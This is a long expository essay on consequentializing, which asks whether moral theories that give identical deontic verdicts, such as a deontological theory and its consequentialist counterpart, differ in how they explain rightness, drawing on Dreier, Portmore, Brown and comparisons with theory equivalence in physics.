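# Whether moral theories that agree on every verdict can still differ: consequentialism, deontology and the explanation of rightness

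## What a moral theory says, and how one theory can copy another's verdicts

Consequentialism and deontology are two broad families of moral theory. Consequentialists hold that whether an act is right depends on how its outcome compares with those of the agent's alternatives. Deontologists hold that some acts, such as breaking a promise or killing an innocent person, can be wrong even when they lead to the best outcome. Textbooks usually present the two as disagreeing about what people ought to do. If a doctor could save several patients by killing a healthy one for her organs, a simple consequentialist theory would require the killing and a deontological theory would forbid it.

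Since the 1990s some philosophers have argued that this disagreement is shallower than it looks. They say that for almost any theory that forbids some acts whatever good they would do, one can build a consequentialist theory on which exactly the same acts are right and wrong. James Dreier, who named this construction consequentializing, concludes that the original and the copy are one theory in two notations. Douglas Portmore, who has done much to develop the construction, thinks they still give competing explanations of why the acts are right or wrong. Paul Hurley points out that the copying also works in reverse, and denies that the match supports consequentialism at all.

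### Verdicts and explanations

A moral theory has two functions, which the philosopher Baumann calls extensional and explanatory in *Going Algorithmic*. The extensional function is to classify acts as required, permitted or wrong. These classifications are deontic verdicts, and a theory's extension is the full set of deontic verdicts it gives over all possible cases. (Verdicts such as "good" and "better" are evaluative, and bear directly on what to want but only indirectly on what to do.) Two theories with the same extension are deontically equivalent. Theories that agree about every promise anyone has ever made are not equivalent if they disagree about a promise that nobody has made yet.

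*Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011) describes a theory's verdicts formally. A choice situation consists of an agent *i* and a finite set *A* of possible worlds, where each world is the complete way things would go if the agent took one of the available options. For the purpose of comparing verdicts, a theory is a function *R* that picks out, for every agent and every such set, the worlds that the agent is permitted to bring about. Deontically equivalent theories have the same function.

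The explanatory part of a moral theory identifies what makes acts right or wrong. A believer might hold that acts are right because they accord with God's will, and that God wills obedience to the Ten Commandments. On this theory, lying is wrong because God wills people not to lie. Accordance with God's will is the theory's right-making feature, which is the feature that makes an act right according to the theory. Philosophers use the word "grounding" for this relation between a fact and the more basic facts in virtue of which it obtains.

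*Can Consequentialization Advance the Cause of Consequentialism?* (Sachs 2008) distinguishes two kinds of claim that are easy to confuse. A moral principle states necessary or sufficient conditions for an act's being right or wrong, while a "determination claim" identifies the facts that ground its rightness or wrongness. They differ because an "if and only if" statement can be true without specifying which side explains the other. For example, a triangle has three equal sides if and only if it has three equal angles, but this doesn't establish whether the sides explain the angles or the angles explain the sides.

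Act-consequentialism, the version of consequentialism at issue in this debate, is a claim about what grounds an act's rightness. Portmore, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* entry, defines it as the view that an act is ultimately right because no available alternative has a higher-ranked outcome. The definition leaves open how to rank outcomes. Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism ranks them by the balance of pleasure over pain for everyone, and ethical egoism ranks them by how good they are for the agent. Consequentializers look for a ranking that reproduces the verdicts of a non-consequentialist theory, called the target theory. The theory they build is its counterpart. Brown leaves the grounding claim out of his definition of consequentialism to make it as easy as possible to copy a target theory's verdicts. On Portmore's definition, a theory without that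 claim would not be act-consequentialist.

The usual motive for copying another theory's verdicts is mixed feelings about utilitarianism. Utilitarianism implies that people may torture or kill the innocent whenever this would produce slightly more pleasure overall, which few can accept. Yet many who reject the theory still find it attractive. The philosopher Philippa Foot, a critic of utilitarianism, attributed its appeal to the "rather simple thought" that preferring a worse state of affairs to a better one can never be right. A counterpart theory would let someone keep a thought of this kind while rejecting the verdicts about torture.

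### Abe, Bert and Carl

Portmore's example in the encyclopedia concerns three men who have each made a promise. If Abe keeps his promise, Bert and Carl will break theirs; if he breaks it, they will keep theirs. The promises matter equally and nothing else is at stake. Common-sense morality forbids Abe to break his promise, even though only one promise would then be broken instead of two. A prohibition that holds even when breaking it would prevent more acts of the same kind by others is called a constraint.

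In the outcome *Keep*, Abe keeps his promise and the other two break theirs. In the outcome *Break*, Abe breaks his and the other two keep theirs. To copy the common-sense verdict, a consequentialist must rank *Keep* above *Break*.

Traditional utilitarians cannot even get the easier verdict that Abe should not break a promise for no gain. They tend to count only what an act causes as its outcome, so if breaking the promise and keeping it lead to equal pleasures and pains, the two acts are equally good. To copy this verdict, a consequentialist first widens the notion of an outcome to include everything that would be the case if the agent performed the act, including the fact that the agent performed it. Baumann quotes Dreier's term for such facts, "constitutive" consequences. For example, the fact that I have told a lie is a consequence of my lying, but my lying does not cause it in the way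 it might cause someone to miss a train.

Since the breach of promise is now part of the outcome, the copyist can treat it as bad in itself. If each broken promise counts −1, an outcome with a pointless breach ranks below an otherwise identical outcome without it, so the theory gives the right verdict in the easy case.

The theory still gives the wrong verdict in Abe's case. *Keep* contains two broken promises and scores −2, while *Break* contains one and scores −1, so the theory requires Abe to break his promise. A heavier penalty for promise-breaking does not change the verdict, because it applies to Bert's and Carl's breaches as well as Abe's. Robert Nozick described the same problem for rights in 1974. If rights violations are simply bad things to minimize, a view he called a "utilitarianism of rights", then people will sometimes have to violate a right to prevent two other violations.

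Suppose the copyist gives Abe's promise extra weight, so that breaking it counts −3 and breaking either of the others counts −1. Now *Break* scores −3 and *Keep* scores −2, so Abe must keep his promise. But suppose Bert is in Abe's position and can make Abe and Carl keep their promises by breaking his own. The constraint forbids Bert to break his promise, just as it forbade Abe. On the new weights, though, keeping it scores −4 and breaking it scores −1, so the theory requires Bert to break it. To match the constraint in both cases, a single scale would have to give Abe's promise more weight than Bert's and also less, which is impossible.

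An argument by Brown shows that changing the weights on the shared scale will not make it match the constraint's verdicts. Suppose Abe alone breaks a promise in one world and Bert alone does in another. If either man has a choice between these worlds, the constraint requires him to choose the one in which the other man breaks the promise. A single ranking either puts one world above the other or ties them, so it cannot require the two men to choose different worlds.

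The argument assumes that two agents can face a choice between the same worlds. Brown admits this is unrealistic, and a few philosophers have tried to use this point to avoid the argument's conclusion. Kieran Setiya and Tom Dougherty have explored a shared ranking that places harmful acts especially low when someone does them *in order to* prevent others of the same kind. If the ranking covered promises, everyone, including Bert and Carl, would have reason to want Abe not to break his. In *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions*, Portmore finds it deeply implausible that people ought to have such an aim, and most consequentializers have taken a different approach.

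### Letting the ranking vary

The other option is to give up the single scale. An agent-relative ranking orders outcomes in a way that may differ between agents, so my breaking a promise can rank lower for me than it does for you. Suppose each agent assigns −3 to each promise he breaks and −1 to each promise anyone else breaks. In Abe's ranking, *Keep* scores −2 and *Break* scores −3, so Abe must keep his promise. If Bert were in Abe's place, Bert's ranking would likewise require him to keep his. A bystander with no promise at stake scores *Keep* at −2 and *Break* at −1, so he may reasonably hope that Abe breaks his promise. The theory is consistent with that hope because it derives what Abe should do from Abe's ranking alone.

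Portmore argues that the rankings differ because Abe has a special responsibility to keep his own promises, but not to see to it that Bert and Carl keep theirs. He thinks this gives Abe a reason to prefer *Keep* that the bystander lacks. "Better relative to Abe" does not mean "better for Abe", since keeping the promise may demand a large sacrifice from him and do nothing for his welfare. Critics doubt that the relative notion has any meaning outside the theory, and Baumann calls it controversial.

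The number −3 determines how strong the constraint is. If Abe could prevent three breaches by breaking his promise, keeping it and breaking it would tie. If he could prevent four, he would have to break it. This weighting suits a target theory on which a large enough gain overrides a constraint. Portmore himself thinks that someone may break a promise to help a friend move if this stops a thousand other people from breaking comparable promises. If the target theory doesn't allow the agent to break a promise to prevent any number of other people's breaches, the copyist ranks outcomes by the agent's own breaches and uses other people's only to settle ties.

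The ranking still fails in one more case. Suppose that if Abe keeps the promise due today, he will break two of his other promises later. Since all the breaches are his, keeping today's promise scores −6 and breaking it scores −3, so his agent-relative ranking requires him to break it. Deontological theories typically forbid this too: Abe may not break a promise now to reduce the number he breaks over his lifetime. To copy that verdict, the copyist gives the heavy weight only to a breach that Abe would commit in acting now, and counts every other breach, including his own later ones, at −1. Keeping today's promise then scores −2, and breaking it scores −3.

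The heavy weight cannot stay on today's promise permanently, just as it could not stay on Abe's when Bert had to choose. When tomorrow's promise falls due, the constraint protects that one, so the ranking has to be relative to a time as well as to an agent. Hammerton (2017), in *Agent-Relativity and the Foundations of Moral Theory*, correspondingly distinguishes moment-relative moral rules from moment-neutral ones. How much of this relativity a counterpart needs depends on the theory it copies. Portmore would let someone break one promise to help a friend move in order to avoid breaking a comparable promise on each of five later occasions. A theory with that verdict needs less relativity to time than the theory that forbids Abe the trade.

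### From early versions to a general recipe

The two main devices, the wide notion of an outcome and the relative ranking, are older than the word "consequentializing". Andrew Oldenquist argued in 1966 that the line between an act and its consequences has no moral importance, because almost anything a person does can count as a consequence of something else they did. Lying is a consequence of speaking in a certain way, so a consequentialist would be able to take account of it. John Atwell objected three years later that a student's cheating may consist in writing answers on cards and looking at them during the exam, without being a further event that those movements cause. The constitutive notion of consequences avoids this objection because it does not require the cheating to be an effect of anything.

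The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, who wanted a consequence-based morality that could make room for rights, brought relative rankings into the discussion in the early 1980s. In *Against Evaluator Relativity*, a reply to Sen, Regan credits him with introducing a form of consequence-based morality in which the evaluation of outcomes depends on who is evaluating. Sen could draw on a recent distinction between reasons that refer back to the agent and reasons that do not, which Thomas Nagel had made in 1970. Derek Parfit supplied the terms "agent-relative" and "agent-neutral" in 1979. In 1991, John Broome held both parts of the later view. He counted the fact that someone has done an act among the act's consequences, and he argued that a theory can rest on a "better than" relation that differs between agents.

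Dreier (1993), in *Structures of normative theories*, generalized the procedure, which he credited to Broome and Sen. His advice was to take the features of acts that the target theory treats as relevant and "build them into the consequences". If the target forbids promise-breaking, the counterpart counts a broken promise as a bad consequence. If the prohibition is absolute, the counterpart gives that consequence a negative weight that takes priority over everything else. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, restated the recipe as insisting that whatever considerations determine an act's rightness on the target theory also determine how its outcome ranks.

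Both statements leave the copyist to work out the weights. Portmore has also described a more mechanical method, the Footian procedure, which starts from the target's judgments. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, the copyist ranks the outcome of every act that the target permits above the outcome of every available alternative that it forbids. Where the target treats one act as morally better than another, the copyist ranks the first act's outcome higher by the same degree. The target permits Abe to keep his promise and forbids him to break it, so the copyist ranks *Keep* above *Break*. The copyist doesn't need −1s and −3s, or any view about Abe's special responsibility. When the procedure can be carried out, the two theories' verdicts match in every possible case, because the copyist derived the ranking from the target's verdicts.

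The deontic equivalence thesis is the claim that such a copy is always available. In Portmore's 2007 wording, quoted by Sachs, any "remotely plausible non-consequentialist theory" has a consequentialist counterpart that "yields, in every possible world, the exact same set of deontic verdicts". These verdicts include "supererogatory", the term for acts that go beyond what duty requires. Dreier's 2011 version, the extensional equivalence thesis, is that every plausible moral view has a consequentialist equivalent such that "the two views agree on the deontic status of every act". Neither version implies that a single consequentialist theory matches all the others, and each theory may need its own counterpart.

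The word "plausible" restricts both statements. Consequentializers mostly use it to exclude theories with an awkward structure, such as those that allow situations where every option is wrong. Baumann remarks that they cannot use it too freely, since the more theories they dismiss as implausible, the less interesting the thesis becomes. Brown, among others, disputes that every theory can have a counterpart, arguing that several familiar kinds cannot be copied. Dreier and Portmore instead disagree about what follows if the copying succeeds.

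## Ways in which two moral theories can be the same

Dreier and Portmore disagree about whether a target theory and its counterpart are the same theory, and the answer depends partly on what "the same" means. Two theories can give the same verdicts about some acts, give the same verdicts about all possible acts, rank the options in the same way, treat the same features of the options as relevant, or mean exactly the same thing. Theories that are the same in one of these ways can still differ in the next.

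### From a few verdicts to a full ranking

The weakest kind of sameness is agreement on a finite list of cases. Suppose one theory forbids all lies and another forbids all lies except those that save a life. Both forbid lies told for money or out of embarrassment, so they agree on any list made up only of such lies. They still disagree about some real acts, because people have lied to save lives.

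Two theories can agree about every act that anyone ever performs and still differ. Utilitarians hold that people should always produce the most happiness. A rival theory might agree, except that it requires the agent to toss a coin when a choice affects more than a trillion trillion people. If nobody ever faces such a choice, the theories agree about all actual acts and disagree only about merely possible ones. Akhlaghi (2024), in *How are ethical theories explanatory?*, interprets utilitarianism as a claim about all possible acts. On this reading, the coin-tossing theory contradicts utilitarianism, and the two are not deontically equivalent.

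Deontically equivalent theories may rank the options differently. Suppose Dana has a free evening and can either read or visit a lonely neighbour, and two theories permit both. On one theory neither option is morally better, while on the other visiting is better but goes beyond duty. If the theories differ only in this way, they permit the same options in every possible case. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, suggest recording the extra information with a second function, which picks out the permitted options that a saint or hero would choose. Portmore's equivalence thesis covers supererogatory acts, so his counterpart theories must match this information too.

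For some theories, though, the verdicts determine the ranking. Suppose a theory permits only the highest-ranked available options, and all of them, on one fixed ranking. Suppose also that any two options could be the only ones available. In a choice between *x* and *y*, the theory then permits *x* if and only if *x* ranks at least as high as *y*. The whole ranking can be worked out from these pairwise verdicts, so two theories of this type that agree on every verdict must rank the options the same way.

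Two theories with the same ranking may still differ in their explanation of why one option ranks above another. One theory might rank outcomes by how much happiness they contain. Another might rank them by how much they would please an ideal spectator, defined as someone whose pleasure is exactly proportional to the amount of happiness. The rankings match in every possible case, but the right-making feature is happiness on the first theory and the spectator's pleasure on the second.

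### Which features matter, and how they weigh

Dietrich and List developed a formal way to describe such differences. They represent a moral theory by specifying which properties of the options matter in each situation and how sets of those properties weigh against each other.

A context *K* is a situation in which someone has to choose. It can include who the agent is and any other relevant circumstances. *A*(*K*) is the set of options available in *K*, and *R*(*K*) is the set of those options that the theory permits. The function *R*, like Brown's, captures only the theory's verdicts.

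A restaurant menu can illustrate the three kinds of properties. "Vegetarian" is an option property, since whether a dish has it doesn't depend on what else is on the menu. "Offers at least two dishes" is a context property, because it depends only on the menu. "Has the most calories" is a relational property, since a dish may have it on one menu and lack it on another.

A reason structure is a pair ⟨*N*, ⊵⟩:

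- *N*, the normative relevance function, assigns to each context *K* the set *N*(*K*) of properties that matter there. Contexts with the same context properties must get the same set, since otherwise nothing about the contexts would account for the difference.
- ⊵, the weighing relation, compares sets of properties. *S* ⊵ *S*′ means that *S* weighs at least as much as *S*′.

To derive the verdicts, take all the properties that option *x* has in context *K* and keep only those in *N*(*K*). Call the resulting set *N*(*x*, *K*). The theory permits an option if its relevant properties weigh at least as much as those of every available option:

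*R*(*K*) = {*x* ∈ *A*(*K*) : *N*(*x*, *K*) ⊵ *N*(*y*, *K*) for every *y* ∈ *A*(*K*)}

For utilitarianism, every relevant property has the form "total welfare is *w*", and the set {total welfare is 15} outweighs the set {total welfare is 10}.

Abe's promise shows how two reason structures can give the same verdicts. Suppose that besides *Keep* and *Break*, Abe has a third option, *Remind*, in which he keeps his promise and phones Bert, who then keeps his, while Carl still breaks his. A theory that forbids people to break their own promises, and otherwise requires them to minimize the total number of broken promises, has at least two reason structures.

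In the *Chooser* structure, the relevant properties for every agent are "the chooser breaks a promise" and the total number of breaches. In the *Named* structure, the total is also relevant, but the other property depends on who is choosing. It is "Abe breaks a promise" when Abe chooses and "Bert breaks a promise" when Bert chooses. Both structures rank any set of properties that includes the agent's own breach below any set that doesn't, and otherwise rank fewer breaches higher.

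| Option | Who breaks a promise | *Chooser* | *Named* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Keep* | Bert and Carl | {two breaches} | {two breaches} |
| *Break* | Abe | {the chooser breaks a promise, one breach} | {Abe breaks a promise, one breach} |
| *Remind* | Carl | {one breach} | {one breach} |

Both structures permit only *Remind*, which involves fewer breaches than *Keep* and, unlike *Break*, no breach by Abe. If Bert chooses among the same three outcomes, both structures permit both *Break* and *Remind*, because he breaks a promise only in *Keep* and the other two outcomes contain one breach each. The verdicts also match for any other agent and options, because "the chooser" always refers to the person whose breaches *Named* singles out.

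The structures explain these verdicts differently. In *Chooser*, the same properties matter to everyone, but whether an outcome has them depends on who is choosing. For instance, *Keep* has the property "the chooser breaks a promise" when Bert chooses but not when Abe does. In *Named*, each outcome has the same properties whoever chooses, but who is choosing affects which of them matter. Dietrich and List write ethical egoism both ways, using either "the agent's welfare" or a particular individual's welfare. They call a theory consequentialist if only option properties ever matter, which makes *Named* consequentialist and *Chooser* non-consequentialist.

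One can object that it is odd for an act to be wrong because of a property that names Abe. Dietrich and List seem to share this worry when they discuss Bernard Williams's example of Jim, who can kill one innocent person to stop a captain from killing ten. They say that a theory that forbids Jim to do this needs a relational property such as "the chooser kills". But they add that this assumes the admissible properties exclude artificial ones, which would let a theory like *Named* give the same verdicts. Dreier and Portmore accept agent-relative theories as consequentialist, so even *Chooser* could count on their broader definition. Whether the theory about promises has a consequentialist version therefore depends on which properties can matter morally and on how one defines consequentialism.

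Reason structures can also represent some theories that no fixed ranking can. In an example from Sen, a polite guest must not take the biggest piece of cake on offer. Given a big, a medium and a small piece, she may take the medium or the small one, so these two must tie at the top of the ranking. If the big piece is gone, she may take only the small one, so it must rank above the medium one. No single ranking of the pieces can meet both requirements. A reason structure can represent her rule by treating "is the biggest piece on offer" as a relevant relational property, which the medium piece has only when the big one is gone.

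A copyist could reply by redescribing the options, so that taking the medium piece when it is the biggest counts as a different option from taking it when a bigger one is available. Dietrich and List show that if each option's description includes its whole context, some ranking will always reproduce the verdicts. But such a ranking only restates the verdicts. Their own framework has the same weakness if it admits properties such as "being option *x* in context *K*", because then every possible set of verdicts has a reason structure. They conclude that we must first decide which properties are serious candidates for making acts right.

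The rule for moving from weights to permissions can also vary. One theory might permit both a career in music and one in medicine because their merits are incomparable, while another permits both because they tie. Dietrich and List prove that one can always replace incomparability with ties without changing any verdict, although the resulting "ties" may not behave like ordinary equality. They point out that the original structure may be more faithful to what its supporters believe.

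### Why "because" separates what "if and only if" does not

Comparing reason structures requires a way to tell when two descriptions pick out the same property. Explanations often distinguish between descriptions that apply to the same things in every possible case. Suppose a machine counts the corners of straight-sided cardboard shapes and drops a shape into a tray if it has three. Any shape with three corners must also have three sides, so "triangular" and "trilateral" apply to the same shapes in every possible case. But the shape fell into the tray because it has three corners, not because it has three sides, since the machine never counted sides. Swapping the two descriptions can therefore make a "because" sentence false even though it leaves an "if and only if" sentence true.

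Ferrari (2008), in *Explaining Right and Wrong*, argues that the same is true of moral explanations. Suppose someone ought to give money to Oxfam because doing so will maximize happiness. "Doing so will maximize happiness" is logically equivalent to "doing so will maximize happiness, and grass is either green or not green". Yet it seems false that the person ought to give *because* giving will maximize happiness and grass is either green or not green, since the colour of grass has no part in explaining the obligation.

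The addition about grass spoils the explanation because it brings in an irrelevant fact, not just because it changes the wording. In another of Ferrari's examples, someone ought to feed a cat called Tiddles because Tiddles is hungry. If the cat's official name is Montgomery, it is equally true that the person ought to feed Montgomery because Montgomery is hungry, so changing the name leaves the explanation intact.

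Ferrari also applies the point to whole theories. On a version of T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong because every principle that would permit it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. The act then has zero permitting principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Having zero such principles is necessarily co-extensive with having zero and fewer than seventeen, but contractualists don't think that the number seventeen helps explain why murder is wrong. Ferrari holds that moral theories are defined by their explanations, so a theory that included the number seventeen in its explanation of wrongness would be a different theory. Schmidt (2017), in *Moral Equivalences and Ethical Theories*, uses a similar standard for individual acts. On his definition, two acts are morally equivalent only if they have the same moral status in virtue of the same non-moral fact.

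If moral theories contained only "if and only if" claims, any two theories that agreed about which acts are right in all possible cases would be the same theory. Akhlaghi calls this the problem of theory collapse and finds it implausible, because ethicists who agreed on every verdict could still disagree about why the acts are right.

### How philosophers of science compare theories

Sameness of meaning is stricter still, because two theories can share a reason structure but differ about why its features matter. W. D. Ross thought that people have several basic duties, such as keeping promises and not harming others, and must weigh them when they conflict. Brad Hooker has argued that his rule-consequentialism, which assesses rules by their consequences, can explain these duties. If the best rules contained exactly Ross's duties and weights, someone making a choice would weigh the same features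 in the same way on either theory. The theories would still differ in meaning, since only Hooker's implies that promises matter because a rule about them has good consequences.

Philosophers of science and metaphysicians have tried to say when two theories make the same claims about the world. Jacinto and Belastegui propose in *Quineanism, Noneism and Metaphysical Equivalence* that theories are equivalent if they are committed to the same propositions and the same entailments between them. By this standard, Ross's theory and Hooker's are different. A theory that gives Abe's own breach a weight of −3 and other people's −1 is equivalent to one that uses −6 and −2, provided only the ratios are meant to matter.

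A case from physics shows why the question can be hard. *String theory*, an attempt at a quantum theory of gravity, describes strings that can travel along a circular dimension and also wind around it. *Dualities in Physics* (2025) gives a formula for a string's mass *M*. If the circle has radius *R*, and the whole numbers *n* and *m* describe the string's momentum and its winding, then

*M*² = *n*²/*R*² + *m*²*R*² + a term for vibrations,

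with lengths measured in units of the string length. Swapping *n* and *m* while replacing *R* with 1/*R* leaves the mass unchanged. For example, *n* = 1, *m* = 3 and *R* = 2 give 36.25 before vibrations, and so do *n* = 3, *m* = 1 and *R* = ½. All the other quantities match too. Yet one description has a circle of radius 2 and the other a circle of radius ½, so anyone who says that they describe the same world has to deny that the circle really has one radius rather than the other.

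Some philosophers compare the form of two theories to decide whether they are the same. *Are General Relativity and Teleparallel Gravity Theoretically Equivalent?* (2024) describes one such test, definitional equivalence, which Clark Glymour proposed. Two theories pass if definitions can be added to each so that the expanded theories are logically equivalent. A moral theory stated in terms of "wrong" and one stated in terms of "permissible" could pass once "wrong" is defined as "not permissible". There are also weaker formal tests, but a formal match must be compatible with a match in the theories' observable predictions.

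Two theories can have the same logical form without being the same theory. Arana Segura points out in *Equivalence and Theory Expansion* that "All lions have stripes" and "All tigers have stripes" share a form but make different claims. One might therefore compare the theories' content, understood as the set of possible worlds in which each theory is true. This distinguishes the claims about lions and tigers, but it gives all necessary truths the same content, so standard set theory and basic arithmetic become equivalent. If fundamental moral principles are necessary, as many philosophers think, the true ones would also have the same content as 2 + 2 = 4. Some philosophers respond with finer-grained notions of content. One proposal distinguishes theories by the grounding relations they posit, which would separate a target theory from its counterpart if they ground rightness in different facts.

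*Hume's dictum as a guide to ontology* (2024) adds that theories should not count as equivalent if they make conflicting claims about what exists. *The Big Picture in Normative Ethics* compares consequentializing with André Kukla's recipe for constructing a rival to any scientific theory. On the rival, the original theory's laws hold while someone is observing, and different laws hold the rest of the time. The two theories predict the same observations but contradict each other about the unobserved world. If verdicts play the role in ethics that observations play in science, deontic equivalence is no stronger than the relation between these two theories.

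### The best case for treating verdicts as all that matters

Instrumentalists in the philosophy of science would reply that a theory's purpose is to fit the observations, so it matters little which we choose among theories that fit them equally well. Dietrich and List compare this with Dreier's view that only extension matters. The case for such a view in ethics starts from the fact that people use moral theories to decide what to do. Two people who correctly follow deontically equivalent theories will agree about which acts are permissible in every possible situation.

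People may need explanations to decide what to do. Väyrynen, in *Explanatory Pluralism in Normative Ethics*, observes that whether a particular lie is wrong depends on why lying is wrong, so someone who knew only that lying is usually wrong would need to know the reason to recognize the exceptions. But a theory's full extension, meaning its verdicts on every case, already includes the exceptions. A defender of verdicts can say that people look for explanations because they know only part of the extension, and that an explanation would change no decision for someone who knew all of it.

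Ethicists often test theories by comparing their verdicts with considered judgments about particular cases. Akhlaghi describes a view on which moral theories, like many theories in physics, only make predictions and contain no claims about what explains what, though people can use the successful theories to construct explanations. On this view, deontically equivalent theories pass and fail the same tests, and it isn't obvious what further fact could make one true and the other false.

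Akhlaghi replies that this undermines the explanations as well. If maximizing happiness always occurs together with some other property *q*, no verdict can show which makes acts right. Akhlaghi therefore thinks that explanatory claims should be part of the theory, so that ethicists can ask in each case whether the act is right because it maximizes happiness or because it has *q*. This makes the question meaningful, but verdicts still can't settle it, so ethicists would have to rely on direct judgments about explanation, like the judgment that the colour of grass is irrelevant to giving to Oxfam, or on general virtues such as simplicity. Someone who trusts only verdicts can fairly ask why they should trust these judgments.

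The defender's most ambitious move is to deny that there are two different properties. According to intensionalism, properties that necessarily occur together are identical. Triangularity is then the same property as trilaterality, and maximizing happiness is the same property as *q*. "Right because it maximizes happiness" and "right because it has *q*" would give the same explanation in different words, as "made of water" and "made of H₂O" do. The right-making features of a target theory and its counterpart would also be identical if each occurs in exactly the acts that the theories permit. Akhlaghi does not claim to have refuted intensionalism, and admits that the argument about *q* assumes it is false.

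Intensionalism has serious drawbacks, however. It implies that torturing children for fun and *wrongly* torturing children for fun are the same property, since every possible instance of one is an instance of the other. It also creates a problem for the explanations it was meant to simplify. If utilitarianism is necessarily true, rightness and maximizing happiness necessarily occur together, so intensionalism implies that they are the same property. Maximizing happiness could then hardly be what *makes* an act right, because a fact would be explaining itself.

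## The argument that theories with the same verdicts are the same theory

James Dreier's argument for identifying a target theory with its counterpart turns on the word "good". Dreier (2011), in *In Defense of Consequentializing*, maintains that someone who accepts a non-consequentialist theory would not really be disagreeing with someone who accepts its consequentialist counterpart. They would have the same view about what to do and would merely put it differently. The argument has two premises and two conclusions:

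1. Every plausible moral theory has a consequentialist counterpart that gives the same deontic verdicts in every possible case.
2. Nothing but extension matters in a moral view.
3. Therefore, a plausible non-consequentialist theory and its counterpart are notational variants, meaning two statements of one theory that differ only in wording.
4. Therefore, the division between consequentialist and non-consequentialist theories is empty.

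Dreier calls the second premise the Extensionality Thesis. If it is true, theories that agree on every verdict cannot differ in anything that matters, which gives the third step. The fourth follows because one could then write any plausible theory in either form. Calling a theory consequentialist would only describe how someone had written it down, much as calling a thermometer Fahrenheit describes its scale.

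In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, S. Andrew Schroeder (2017) grants the first premise for the sake of argument and disputes the second, whereas Brown disputes the first.

### Theories that resist copying

Dreier includes "plausible" in the first premise to exclude theories that allow moral dilemmas, situations in which every available act is wrong. For example, a theory might absolutely forbid violating rights but recognize so many rights that people sometimes cannot avoid violating one. Consequentialism permits an act if no alternative has a higher-ranked outcome. With finitely many options and an ordinary ranking, at least one act always meets this condition, so the theory's consequentialist counterpart cannot reproduce the dilemma. Brown agrees with Dreier that dilemmas are implausible. Martin Peterson has instead proposed a circular ranking, in which *A* outranks *B*, *B*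 outranks *C* and *C* outranks *A*. Every act then has a higher-ranked alternative, so every act is wrong. But a circular ranking is hard to understand as a ranking of how good outcomes are, and Brown's definition of consequentialism rules it out.

Satisficing theories, which permit an act if its outcome is good enough, are harder to dismiss. Brown's example permits an act if it produces at least 80% as much well-being as every alternative. An agent who can produce 80, 100 or 120 units may produce 100 or 120 but not 80, since 80% of 120 is 96. If her options are instead 60, 80 and 100, she may produce either 80 or 100, since 80% of 100 is 80. A ranking must put 100 above 80 to match the first verdict and level with 80 to match the second, so no fixed ranking can match both.

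A copyist could let the ranking vary with the available options, as it already varies with the agent. Brown objects to both kinds of variation because he takes consequentialism to require a single thing, the good, that everyone ought to maximize. He considers the reply that everyone can maximize the same thing in a different way, just as all the runners in a race aim to win, though each needs a different person to finish first. To represent this formally, one would rank pairs, each consisting of a world and an agent. But nobody has to choose between a world for herself and a world for someone else, so a theory's verdicts do not determine how pairs with different agents compare. Many rankings of the pairs would fit the verdicts equally well, and Brown concludes that none of them can be *the* good.

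Dreier can use a looser definition. According to Schroeder, he needs to show only that a relative ranking can fairly count as a ranking of goodness, even if this departs from the ordinary meaning of the word. Portmore has a harder task, since he wants the counterpart to keep whatever makes consequentialism attractive, and an artificial notion of "better" might not be attractive. The first premise may therefore withstand Brown's objections if "consequentialist" covers a very wide range of theories. That would not be a problem for Dreier, who thinks that nothing important depends on the label.

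### Rawls, thermometers and Foot

Dreier supports the Extensionality Thesis with an example from the political philosopher John Rawls, who insisted that producing equality helps to make an act right, but that equality does not make the outcome good. On the consequentialist counterpart of this view, equality is a good feature of outcomes. Suppose a supporter of each theory has to choose between two tax policies that differ only in how equally they distribute income. Both count equality in favour of the same policy and to the same degree. Dreier thinks they would quickly realize that they had no disagreement, only different notations. Schroeder finds this plausible, since equality plays the same role in both theories and is called good in only one.

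Dreier makes a similar point with temperature. If one person says a pot of water is at 100 degrees Celsius and another says it is at 212 degrees Fahrenheit, they agree, because both temperatures correspond to the same average kinetic energy of the molecules. On his view, what matters in ethics is the "active ingredients", meaning the features of outcomes that contribute to the verdict about what to do. Calling some of them "good" is no more significant than calling temperature differences "degrees".

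In both examples, though, the two sides have more in common than the result. Both people in the Rawls example give weight to equality, and both temperature scales measure the same quantity. Theories can give the same verdicts without having any such common element. For instance, one may rank outcomes by happiness and another by the pleasure of an ideal spectator whose pleasure always matches that happiness.

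The examples therefore support a narrower claim than the Extensionality Thesis, that theories are the same if they agree on their verdicts *and* the same features play the same roles in producing those verdicts. Schroeder reads Dreier as relying on this stricter test. Dreier's 1993 recipe is well suited to producing theories that pass it, because it carries over the target theory's relevant features.

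An opponent can object that even this kind of copy adds a step. In the target theory, Abe's act is wrong directly because he would be breaking a promise. In the counterpart, breaking the promise makes the outcome rank lower, and the low rank makes the act wrong. Dreier answers that the added step has no content of its own, because calling one outcome better than another means little more than that it is the one to choose. He credits this thought to Philippa Foot but allows that she might not accept his version of it.

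Foot was wary of philosophers asking in the abstract, "How good is this state of affairs?" Voorhoeve, introducing an interview with her, says she tried to return the phrase "a good state of affairs" to its everyday use in talk about what a benevolent person should want. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argued that we understand "the best outcome" only as the one benevolence most favours among the outcomes of acts that justice permits. Justice does not permit a doctor to kill a healthy patient for her organs, so a consequentialist cannot defend the killing by saying that it leads to the best outcome.

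Foot's view also removes an apparent paradox in theories with constraints. Scheffler (1985) points out that such theories seem to imply that morality sometimes forbids people to produce the best state of affairs they can. The theories do not imply this if nobody can identify the best state of affairs without first asking what justice permits.

Dreier takes from Foot the idea that our notion of a good outcome depends on its role in proper choice. Any content it has apart from that role, he writes, is "too weak and thin for it to come apart" from the notion of what to choose. A. C. Ewing had made a stronger claim in 1939, when he defined "the good" as whatever people ought, all else equal, to bring into existence. On Ewing's definition, a deontologist who says it can be wrong to bring about the best outcome is misusing the word "best". Dreier avoids this implication by allowing that "good"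 may have some further meaning, but not enough to separate goodness from choice. He does not argue for this at length, and Schroeder notes that he calls it a "suspicion" and a "hunch".

### Two other conclusions from the same match

Dreier had drawn a different conclusion in his 1993 paper, where he said that "every moral view is consequentialist" and that common-sense moralists are out to maximize the good as much as anyone. He wanted to remove what he called a stigma from common-sense morality. Its defenders seem to say that people must sometimes do less good than they could, which sounds paradoxical. They don't have to say this if their morality is itself a form of consequentialism.

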